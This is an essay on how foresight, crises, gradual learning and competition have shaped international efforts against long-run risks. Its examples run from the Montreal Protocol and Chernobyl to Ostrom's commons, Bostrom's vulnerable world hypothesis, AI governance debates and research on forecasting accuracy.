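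The ozone hole over Antarctica changed the politics, because a "hole" was much easier to picture than a declining trend. Ozone there had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Serious negotiations began in December 1986, while scientists were still arguing about the cause. Nine months later, about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production by 1998. This was a compromise between the Americans, who had proposed a cut of 95 per cent, and the Europeans, who wanted a freeze. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

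The Montreal Protocol came after visible damage to the ozone layer but before most of the harm to people, because skin cancers take decades to develop. Foresight alone had produced a weak treaty, and it took a warning people could see to get a strong one. The warning was useful only because scientists already knew from earlier research which chemicals to suspect.

### Why it paid the United States to act alone

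President Reagan's cabinet was divided over the treaty. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several agencies questioned the science and opposed deep cuts (National Security Archive, *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero*, 2024). The Council of Economic Advisers had also been sceptical, but its cost-benefit analysis of May 1987 estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. It estimated that a further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths.

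On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not "have the answers". By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supported. Nobody knows exactly what persuaded him. The National Security Archive credits Secretary of State George Shultz's lobbying and the economists' analysis, and adds that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened conservatives in the administration. The State Department had also warned that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict American industry anyway.

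The EPA made its own estimates, which Sunstein reproduces (in 1985 dollars):

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these figures, each dollar the United States spent on acting alone would have brought Americans about $65 in benefits. Sunstein concludes that the country was not in a prisoner's dilemma, since it would gain from acting whatever other countries did. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' production was growing and American restraint alone would only have delayed the damage.

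Countries with less to gain were tempted to free ride. European governments wanted only a freeze, and developing countries expected to need more refrigerators. Ozone loss also causes skin cancer mainly in people with light skin, so some developing countries expected fewer benefits. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, lists the ozone layer among problems that roughly resemble the prisoner's dilemma.

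The American calculation was self-interested, but it covered an unusually long period. It included deaths up to 2165, mostly of people who had not yet been born. The EPA also discounted future benefits at a low rate, which Sunstein says may reflect some altruism towards later generations of Americans. But the decision did not depend on benefits to those generations. If only 2 per cent of the benefits of acting alone had gone to living Americans, they would have gained about $27 billion, still more than the cost. Sunstein allows that the EPA may have had an interest in making the treaty look good, but no systematic analysis at the time found it a bad deal for the country.

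### What the producers wanted

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted regulation for years. In the 1970s one of its executives told senators that the ozone hypothesis was "purely speculative". In September 1986 the company endorsed international limits, after two of its scientists concluded that growing production would cause significant ozone loss.

DuPont also had commercial reasons for supporting an international limit, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain in *There's Money in the Air*. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had identified some substitutes, but they would sell for five to ten times as much, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were available. An international limit would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont's research skill would give it an advantage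 there. Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

Substitutes for CFCs were neither cheap nor ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, although people often credit them for its success. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making the most damaging CFCs. It was then selling $600 million of CFCs a year, about a quarter of the world's supply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Substitutes for the key uses were still at least five years away, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported. It helped that CFCs made up only a small part of a refrigerator's price, so even an expensive substitute would add little to it. The switch eventually cost less than governments had expected.

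Earlier foresight helped to create these incentives. The aerosol ban was based on a theory, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of it. They then had less to lose from an international agreement and more reason to look for substitutes. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, argues that the Reagan administration used the protocol to impose on other countries a level of protection that Americans already had. If so, the United States was pursuing its own interests in 1987, but those interests came partly from precautions it had taken nine years earlier.

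### Making it costly to stay out

A treaty between the main producers could have failed if factories had moved to countries outside it. The negotiators prevented this with trade rules. UNEP's *Article 4* required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later to ban imports of products that contained them. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans by proving that it kept to the limits.

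Barrett thinks this threat was believable, unlike many in his models, because of "trade leakage", the tendency of production to move to countries without limits. A party that banned imports from those countries would protect both its own manufacturers and the ozone that its cuts had saved. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that no party ever had to impose the bans. When Russia later threatened to break the rules, an implied threat of trade restrictions was enough to change its mind.

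India and China had complained that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population were responsible for more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 rich countries paid the costs of their doing so, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. Every country has since joined the protocol, and the EPA estimates that it will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2100.

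The protocol also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. A study that Barrett cites found that by 2007 the protocol had cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to. People knew about this connection at the time, and DuPont's 1986 position statement had "greenhouse" in its title. But governments signed the treaty to protect the ozone layer. This is close to a counterexample to the strong reading of the claim, since governments reduced one long-run risk while trying to deal with another. It only slightly weakens the moderate reading, because nobody can count on the same chemicals causing both problems.

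### Space, lasers, computers and asteroids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and the Moon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could have put them there at the time, and neither gave up much, because a missile on the ground was cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than a bomb circling the Earth. Both had also seen some of the danger in 1962, when an American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites. Self-interest and the small number of countries involved explain most of this success. Foresight helped with the timing, because a weapon is easier to give up before armed forces have built their plans around it.

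Foresight played a larger part in the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross had been holding expert meetings on them since 1989, and campaigners persuaded governments that deliberately blinding soldiers was unacceptable. The United States was developing such weapons, and a Chinese company had already put one up for sale. But governments gave up little by accepting the ban, because it covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

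Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. Programmers had warned about this since the 1970s, but most organisations left the repairs until the 1990s. The consulting firm Gartner estimated that the repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. Organisations acted mainly out of self-interest, because a bank that repaired its own systems kept most of the benefit. The deadline was also certain, so no manager could hope that the failure would come decades later. Governments mainly helped with information. For example, a 1998 US law gave companies some legal protection when they shared what they knew about the problem.

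There were few serious computer failures on 1 January 2000. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia had little trouble despite spending much less than the United States, which may mean that the Americans overspent. But Italy and Russia also depended less on computers and could use repairs that others had already paid for.

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal slightly late. This was clearly foresight, because no one on record had died from the impact of such an asteroid, though a comet that struck Jupiter in 1994 had made the danger easier to imagine. The search cost only a few million dollars a year at first, and one country could do most of it. Congress later asked NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. That was much harder and more expensive,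 and NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline.

### Do people really sleepwalk into disaster?

These successes may be more typical than they seem. The researcher Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster once they see it coming, an error he calls "sleepwalk bias". One of his examples is Karl Marx, who did not expect the ruling classes to make the changes that would prevent a revolution. Schubert thinks the bias arises mainly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because forecasters often confuse a prediction of what will happen with a warning about what will happen if nobody acts.

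The cartoonist Scott Adams proposed a "law of slow-moving disasters", which says that humanity always finds a way to avoid a disaster it can see approaching slowly. His examples include the mass starvation that Malthus feared, running out of oil, and nuclear war. The law is too strong, because many fisheries collapsed after people had seen the danger, and climate change is doing serious damage after decades of warnings. Luck may also be a large part of why there has been no nuclear war. Adams could reply that people hadn't really seen these dangers coming, but that would make his law impossible to disprove.

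Schubert distinguishes his claim from Adams's prediction of how things will turn out once everything is taken into account. Schubert gives only one reason for thinking that forecasts of disaster are too gloomy, and accepts that other reasons may outweigh it. He also accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and warns against using his argument as an excuse to do less about existential risks.

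Even if Schubert is right, people may still need foresight. In most of his examples, people avoided disaster because someone noticed the danger in time. His argument counts against the belief that warnings usually go unheeded, but not against the belief that coordination depends on warnings.

### Forecasts that prevent themselves

A forecast of disaster can turn out wrong because it persuades people to act. Suppose a pandemic has an 80 per cent chance of happening if a government does nothing and a 10 per cent chance if it prepares, and the government will prepare only if experts put the risk at 50 per cent or more. If the experts say 80 per cent, the government prepares and the risk falls to 10 per cent. If they say 10 per cent, it does nothing and the risk stays at 80 per cent. Any other number would also be wrong, because the risk can only be 10 or 80 per cent.

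*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts. Experts could put the chance of a catastrophe at 80 per cent if the government does nothing and 10 per cent if it prepares. This forecast is accurate whatever the government decides, and it shows how much the decision matters.

A reader of that article objected that the paradox is rarer than it looks, because most responses are gradual. Suppose the risk is 60 per cent if the government does nothing, and each percentage point in the forecast leads it to prepare enough to lower the risk by half a point. A forecast of 40 per cent would then lower the risk by 20 points, to 40 per cent, and would be correct. The experts could find this number only if they knew how the government would respond, which Schubert thinks forecasters tend to misjudge.

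When a warning works, it can look like a mistake. Suppose people receive ten sound warnings, act on six and ignore four. History books will record the four disasters, but many people will conclude that the six dangers they avoided were never real. More than ten years after the Montreal Protocol, for example, Lieberman argued in *Doomsday Déjà vu* that ozone depletion had been "far less serious and imminent than originally stated". Observers cannot check this claim just by looking at the ozone layer today, because the protocol removed most of the chemicals that would have damaged it.

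Lists of famous failures therefore make people look worse at prevention than they are. But some disasters that seem to have been averted were false alarms, so counting every quiet outcome as a success would be just as misleading. Lists of survived dangers, like Adams's, are also biased, because nobody would be left to add a disaster that killed everyone.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

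People foresaw nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change too, so something besides foresight must separate the successes from the failures. Most of the successes had most of these features:

1. The danger had a narrow cause that a rule could name, such as a group of chemicals or a type of weapon.
2. At least one powerful country or company gained by acting even if others did not, or gave up very little.
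3. Only a few countries or companies had to change, or those taking part could make it costly to stay out.
4. The others could find out who was breaking the rules, or it did not matter to them.

The climate negotiations lacked the first three. In 1946, international control of the atomic bomb involved only two main countries, but at least one badly wanted the weapon and neither could easily check on the other.

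A list drawn from a few cases will fit those cases, so it needs testing on others. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 fits well. Twelve countries agreed not to put military bases or test nuclear weapons on a continent where none of them urgently needed to do either. Each could inspect the others' stations, and the treaty has held. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 met the first three conditions. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, partly because it had nuclear ones. But the convention didn't provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

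The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 shows that the second condition has to last. Delegates banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, when balloons were nearly useless for bombing. By the next conference, in 1907, aircraft looked more promising, and France, Germany and several other powers declined to renew the ban. The delegates of 1899 had also banned shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which that ban did not mention.

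These three cases give the list some support, but they are not a random sample. The conditions also tend to occur together, so a handful of treaties cannot show which one matters most. The conditions can also change over time. In 1980 DuPont was fighting regulation, its substitutes were too toxic or too expensive, and European governments opposed any strict limit. Someone applying this list to the ozone layer that year would probably have predicted failure.

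## Can crises, competition or trial and error replace foresight?

Serious negotiations on limiting CFCs began only after scientists found a hole in the ozone layer. A shock that comes early enough may therefore make up for a shortage of foresight. Gradual learning might also make up for it if people can correct their mistakes, as might competition if countries and companies that look ahead outlast those that don't.

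### How a disaster opens a window

A policy can stay the same for decades when a small group controls both how people see an issue and who gets a say in it. Political scientists call this a policy monopoly (Brookings, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026), and a disaster can break it.

In 1984, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), John Kingdon divided policy-making into three streams: the problems competing for officials' attention, the solutions that experts and lobbyists have ready, and politics, which includes who governs and what mood officials think the public is in. When the three come together, a "window of opportunity" opens for reform. A disaster can help open that window by acting as what Kingdon called a focusing event, which draws attention to a neglected problem.

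The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the term more precisely. A potential focusing event, in his definition, is sudden and fairly rare, and either causes harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. He calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will get. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that the effect of such events also depends on which groups are active in the field.

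When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the coast of Alaska in 1989, Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for fourteen years. Birkland credits public anger at the visible damage with ending the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and people were already divided over nuclear power.

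Most disasters lead to little policy change. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that windows for policy change usually open after several similar events, not one. School shootings get a great deal of attention in the United States but seldom lead to new laws, because rival groups promote competing accounts of the problem. COVID-19 did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it developed over weeks and experts had expected something like it, and climate change fits even less well.

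Officials also find it easier to act after a disaster if they can say that nobody could have foreseen it. An official who ignored a warning has to explain why, so she may prefer to defend the old policy.

### Chernobyl, the banks and the case for waiting

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on telling other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. They could move this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

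The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to larger reforms. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for dangers. The Basel III agreement of 2010 raised the capital that banks must hold, which is owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The requirement for the highest-quality capital rose from 2 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7 per cent, including a safety buffer.

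Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this history to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House. They argue that global rules for AI have failed because of incentives, not a lack of foresight. In their view, the United States has no reason to restrict its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outside inspectors examining how its companies train their models. They think rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too harmful.

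If a crisis convinced two rival governments that racing was dangerous enough, it could turn their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But a crisis can also show how powerful a technology is. Hiroshima made Stalin more determined to have a bomb.

Chatham House compares three crises to find out when a crisis leads to reform. One is the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in a single day and the attackers demanded payment.

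| Crisis | Who was harmed | What was already in place | International result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks, 2007–08 | All major economies at once | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | New capital rules and stronger oversight |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Computer users in 100 countries, including British hospitals | National cyber agencies, but no international body with authority | Little beyond clearer norms |
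| COVID-19 | Every country, though governments blamed one another | A World Health Organization that could not enforce its rules | Weak commitments |

In the 2008 financial crisis, all the major powers suffered at once, experts understood how the panic was spreading, and institutions with the authority to act already existed. Chatham House thinks an AI crisis with these features would offer the best chance of lasting rules. Three cases are too few to establish this. These conditions may also favour countries that are already powerful, since poorer countries hurt by the 2008 crisis had little say in the new rules.

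Even if the argument is right, it does not remove the need for foresight. Chatham House finds that crises mostly put existing mechanisms to use and seldom create new ones. It therefore recommends drafting treaties, agreeing on unacceptable risks and deciding who would take charge in advance. Someone has to do this work without a crisis to motivate them, because even if a disaster makes governments willing to sign a treaty, they still need a good draft. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) argues that governments should start building an international AI agency now.

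### Do warning shots change anything?

People who worry about AI use "warning shot" for an event that reveals a much larger danger while there is still time to act. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022) that governments would probably fail to make use of one. He had urged others to treat the response to COVID-19 as a practice run. His test case was "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a virus more transmissible or dangerous in order to study it.

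Soares thought this research should have been easy to stop, because much of it depended on public money and, by his account, only about half a dozen researchers were keen on it. Yet governments kept funding it even after a pandemic that killed millions of people. He sees little reason to expect them to succeed at the harder problem of AI, where enormous commercial interests favour rapid progress.

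Soares was too pessimistic about the US government, but its response came five years after the pandemic began and did not lead to a global ban. The United States had paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and resumed it in 2017 with a review of risks and benefits, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021). In May 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who had campaigned for them, says in *Caring, the problem within* that they took 13 years and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed. The research has lost most of its funding since the pandemic but remains legal, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*.

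The example is also ambiguous, because nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory. People who think it came from an animal market have no reason to see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories.

Critics of Soares's article listed cases in which governments had acted sensibly, including aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the computer repairs before 2000, the search for asteroids, and an American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the computer repairs and the asteroid search were responses to forecasts, so they show that governments can act on foresight rather than that they learn from disasters. A better objection is that governments are large and handle some problems better than others, so failure on one problem is weak evidence about another.

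People also have to recognize a warning shot as one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that an effective warning shot must be timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If an AI system behaves alarmingly but does no great damage, people can disagree about whether it is a sign of disaster or a bug that engineers can fix. The *Myth* essay describes taking ChatGPT as a warning, but only after years of working out what such a system would mean. Someone without that preparation could have seen it as a clever toy.

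Expecting people to respond to a crisis can discourage preparation. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* recounts that Google's chief executive called the risk of AI wiping out humanity "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk grew. Many politicians, meanwhile, assume that engineers will solve the problem, so each group is relying on someone else's foresight.

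### Rules for the last disaster

Reforms after a disaster tend to prevent a repeat of it. After 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock from the inside. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still have prevented more deaths than they caused, but their designers were thinking about hijackers in the cabin.

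Reforms also weaken over time. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which an American bank automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Much of its trouble came from government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The rules written after 2008 had concentrated on the risk that borrowers would not repay, and that risk is almost absent from such bonds. The failure did not lead to a crisis like that of 2008, probably partly because of the extra capital at other banks.

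Many laws passed after disasters do less than this. DeLeo and colleagues note that some only increase funding for existing programmes, with no assessment of whether those programmes work.

### What Ostrom's villagers could see

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it unless they divide it into private property or a government takes control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades showing that they often find other solutions. In Törbel, a Swiss village she studied, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and cheating was hard because neighbours could count the cows.

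In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) recounts how she and her colleagues read more than 500 case studies to find those detailed enough to compare. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had their own rules about who could fish and how. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a larger share than among government-run ones.

Ostrom, Burger and colleagues give more evidence from Nepal in *Revisiting the Commons*. Land at the far end of a canal, which gets water last, produced the equivalent of 2.37 full crops a year on farmers' irrigation systems and 1.82 on government systems. One modern government canal replaced five systems that farmers had built from mud, stone and trees. It has never reliably supplied more than two of the villages, because its planners studied the engineering but ignored the farmers' rules.

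Ostrom found eight features that lasting arrangements tended to share, though no particular rule worked everywhere. A review of about 100 later studies found that two-thirds supported her list. Most of the features are hard to reproduce worldwide.

| What lasting groups tended to have | The difficulty worldwide |
| --- | --- |
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Nobody can fence off the atmosphere |
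| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Countries differ greatly in what they would pay and gain |
| A say in the rules for most of those affected | Billions of people are affected, many of them not yet born |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Governments often refuse inspections |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Powerful countries can ignore penalties |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Countries can often refuse to go to court |
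| A government that respects the group's rules | No government stands above countries |
| Several layers of organisation for large resources | This is feasible, but the layers have to agree |

Also, unlike the players in some game-theory models, none of the groups threatened to stop cooperating forever if someone cheated. Barrett thought countries would not carry out such a threat.

These communities managed with only modest foresight. A fisher who catches less each year can see that something is wrong and try a new rule. Ostrom and colleagues explain that users have little reason to organise while a resource is plentiful, and that it is too late once the resource is useless. Users learn at the stage when the damage is noticeable but still reversible. A danger with a sudden threshold may have no such stage.

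Having many communities also limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose ten villages each try their own fishing rules, and each has a 10 per cent chance of destroying its fishery. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, and the survivors can teach the rest. If one authority imposes the same rule on all ten, the chance that they all fail may be 10 per cent. Ostrom and colleagues observe that for global risks "we have only one globe with which to experiment". They add that technology now changes so fast that old lessons often no longer apply. They also note that treaties need each country's consent, so a government can demand privileges before it joins.

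*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* makes the optimistic case that the logic of cooperation is much the same at local and global scales. There are only about 200 countries, and their diplomats know one another. Smaller units can also act first. *The Challenge of Climate Change* asks whether cutting emissions locally also has local benefits. It often does, since a city with less traffic has cleaner air whatever other cities do. But Ostrom (2008), in *Challenge of Common Pool Resources*, accepted that governing at the global scale had proved harder.

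### Will those with long views win?

In *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks competition may eventually produce foresight by itself. He starts from the history of planning. Animals plan for part of a chase, and human foragers planned little further. Farmers had to think a year ahead, because those who ate their seed had nothing to sow. Modern organisations can carry out modest plans lasting a few years. If competition keeps rewarding longer plans, then groups that care about the distant future, such as countries or firms, should one day dominate.

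Hanson likes this path because it needs little coordination. Any city, firm or religion can gain by learning to plan further ahead, without waiting for others. But he sees that it is harder to hold people accountable for long-term plans, because they can retire comfortably before a fifty-year plan goes wrong, whereas a failed five-year plan may end their careers. He suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, as one way to reward good long-term forecasts, although few people have tried them over such periods.

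Long-sighted investors may also gain wealth too slowly. Suppose they own 1 per cent of the world's wealth and reinvest everything at 5 per cent a year. Everyone else spends half their returns, so their wealth grows at 2.5 per cent. The long-sighted investors would own half of all wealth after about 190 years. If Ord is right that the risk of a global catastrophe is at least 17 per cent per century, and that risk stays constant, there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that one would happen first.

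Selection also works only if the careless fail and the careful survive. If two companies start at the same size, and the careful one grows by 4 per cent a year while the careless one grows by 5 per cent, the careless one will be about 2.6 times as large after a century. The careful company takes over the market if an accident then ruins only its rival, but it gains nothing from its care if the accident ruins everyone.

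Even if every country took a long view, some could still free-ride on the efforts of others, and Hanson allows that coordination failures could lead to bad outcomes after long views prevail. He also suggests that, if people cannot learn to take long views, organisations may have to operate with less human control. He is right to be hesitant about this, because an organisation selected for growth might plan patiently for a future that few people want.

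### When the first mistake is the last

Since nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe, Bostrom argued in 2002 that people could not rely on institutions, moral norms or attitudes developed through experience with other dangers. He thought a society needed the foresight to anticipate new kinds of threat and the willingness to make sacrifices to prevent them.

People can still learn from smaller errors. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The designers corrected their physics. But the earlier calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere also depended on physicists having considered every important reaction, and if one they missed had ignited it,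 nobody would have survived to correct the mistake.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in ten million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be about 800 such people today.

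According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, countries cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, so survivors might learn from it, but only after immense harm. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

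He considers restricting dangerous technologies and changing what people want, but doubts that either would be enough. Changing the minds of nine in ten of those 800 people would still leave 80. He therefore discusses much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in. Policing would address the threat from individuals with easily made bombs, and global governance the threat from countries with an incentive to strike first or to pollute.

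Such a system might not work. If it correctly classified 99.9 per cent of people, it would miss about one of the 800 dangerous people and wrongly flag about 8 million others. Someone would also have to specify which materials and actions it should look for, which would require recognising the black ball first.

The greater danger is that whoever controlled the system could use it to stay in power. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian governments have been vulnerable partly because their citizens could see freer and richer countries elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals and might last far longer. Bostrom accepts that surveillance and global governance could create existential risks of their own. He argues for considering them because a world facing almost certain devastation might have no better choice. This argument is strong in the world of easy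 bombs, but much weaker while a black ball is only a possibility. A world authority's mistakes would also affect everyone at once, as with the single fishing rule.

Narrower controls carry less of this danger. Governments can guard enriched uranium without watching every home, because only a few facilities can make it. Whether a new technology has a similar bottleneck is partly luck, and someone has to look for it before the technology spreads.

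### Which risks can each substitute handle?

| Substitute | Works best for | Fails when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis | Sudden harms that countries survive, share and understand, such as bank panics and reactor accidents | The harm is slow or disputed, or the first event is final |
| Gradual learning | Slow, reversible damage that users can see, such as overfishing | The danger crosses a threshold without warning, or nobody can try different rules |
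| Selection | Failures that ruin the careless and spare the careful, such as bad investments | One failure ruins everyone, or comes before the careful prevail |

Many long-run risks have smaller versions that people survive. A moderate pandemic can prompt reforms that help against a worse one, and the Cuban missile crisis made a nuclear test ban easier to achieve. For these risks, people need enough foresight to make good use of the smaller harm, which is easier than predicting the large one unaided. Crises, competition, and trial and error cannot replace foresight when a harm is sudden, unprecedented and final. People who have not foreseen such a harm can only hope that a rule made for another purpose will protect them.

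## Can the future be foreseen well enough to act on?

Critics object that foresight is too unreliable to build institutions on, because forecasts of unprecedented harms may be wrong and rules based on a bad forecast can do damage of their own. This objection concerns both how well people forecast and how much accuracy a sensible decision needs.

### How far ahead have researchers tested forecasts?

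The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts over 20 years, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Most of the estimates concerned political and economic events one to five years ahead. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts did barely better than someone assigning equal chances to three possible outcomes, though they beat a group of undergraduates. They were also overconfident. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events experts were 90 per cent sure of happened about 70 per cent of the time.

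In later experiments, researchers found ways to forecast more accurately. From 2011 to 2013 an American intelligence agency ran a forecasting tournament on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some about 45 minutes of training in probability. In the second year they put the first year's 60 best forecasters into teams of "superforecasters".

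They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened and adds up the results for all possible outcomes. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers "50 per cent" to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. These are the average scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Last week |
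| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back towards the average in the second year, so it was not just luck. In the same tournament, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the best forecasters tended to be open-minded and to revise their forecasts often. Superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a large improvement, but it adds only eight months, and many long-run risks are decades away. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and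 418 at most.

Evidence about longer periods is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that testing ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. Tetlock, however, had a few old forecasts precise enough to score. In 1988 he asked 13 people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question and another about changes to national borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

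Specialists clearly did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons. When they put the chance above one half, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. One plausible reason for the difference is that a country has to take certain technical steps to build a bomb, while nobody has found comparable rules for when a region will secede.

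So some people can forecast some subjects far enough ahead to be useful. The study cannot show that this is common, because it included only 15 nuclear specialists, and Tetlock and his colleagues chose subjects that change slowly.

Tetlock and colleagues also asked forecasters about nuclear war. In 1997, specialists put the chance of one by 2022 at 11 per cent on average, and other forecasters put it at 18 per cent. The specialists scored better because no war came, but a war in that period would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues note that the true risk may have been 5 per cent a year, or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 per cent a year, the world had a 28 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years.

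A good record on short-range forecasts may not help us decide whose long-range views to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risks. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply assuming that current trends would continue.

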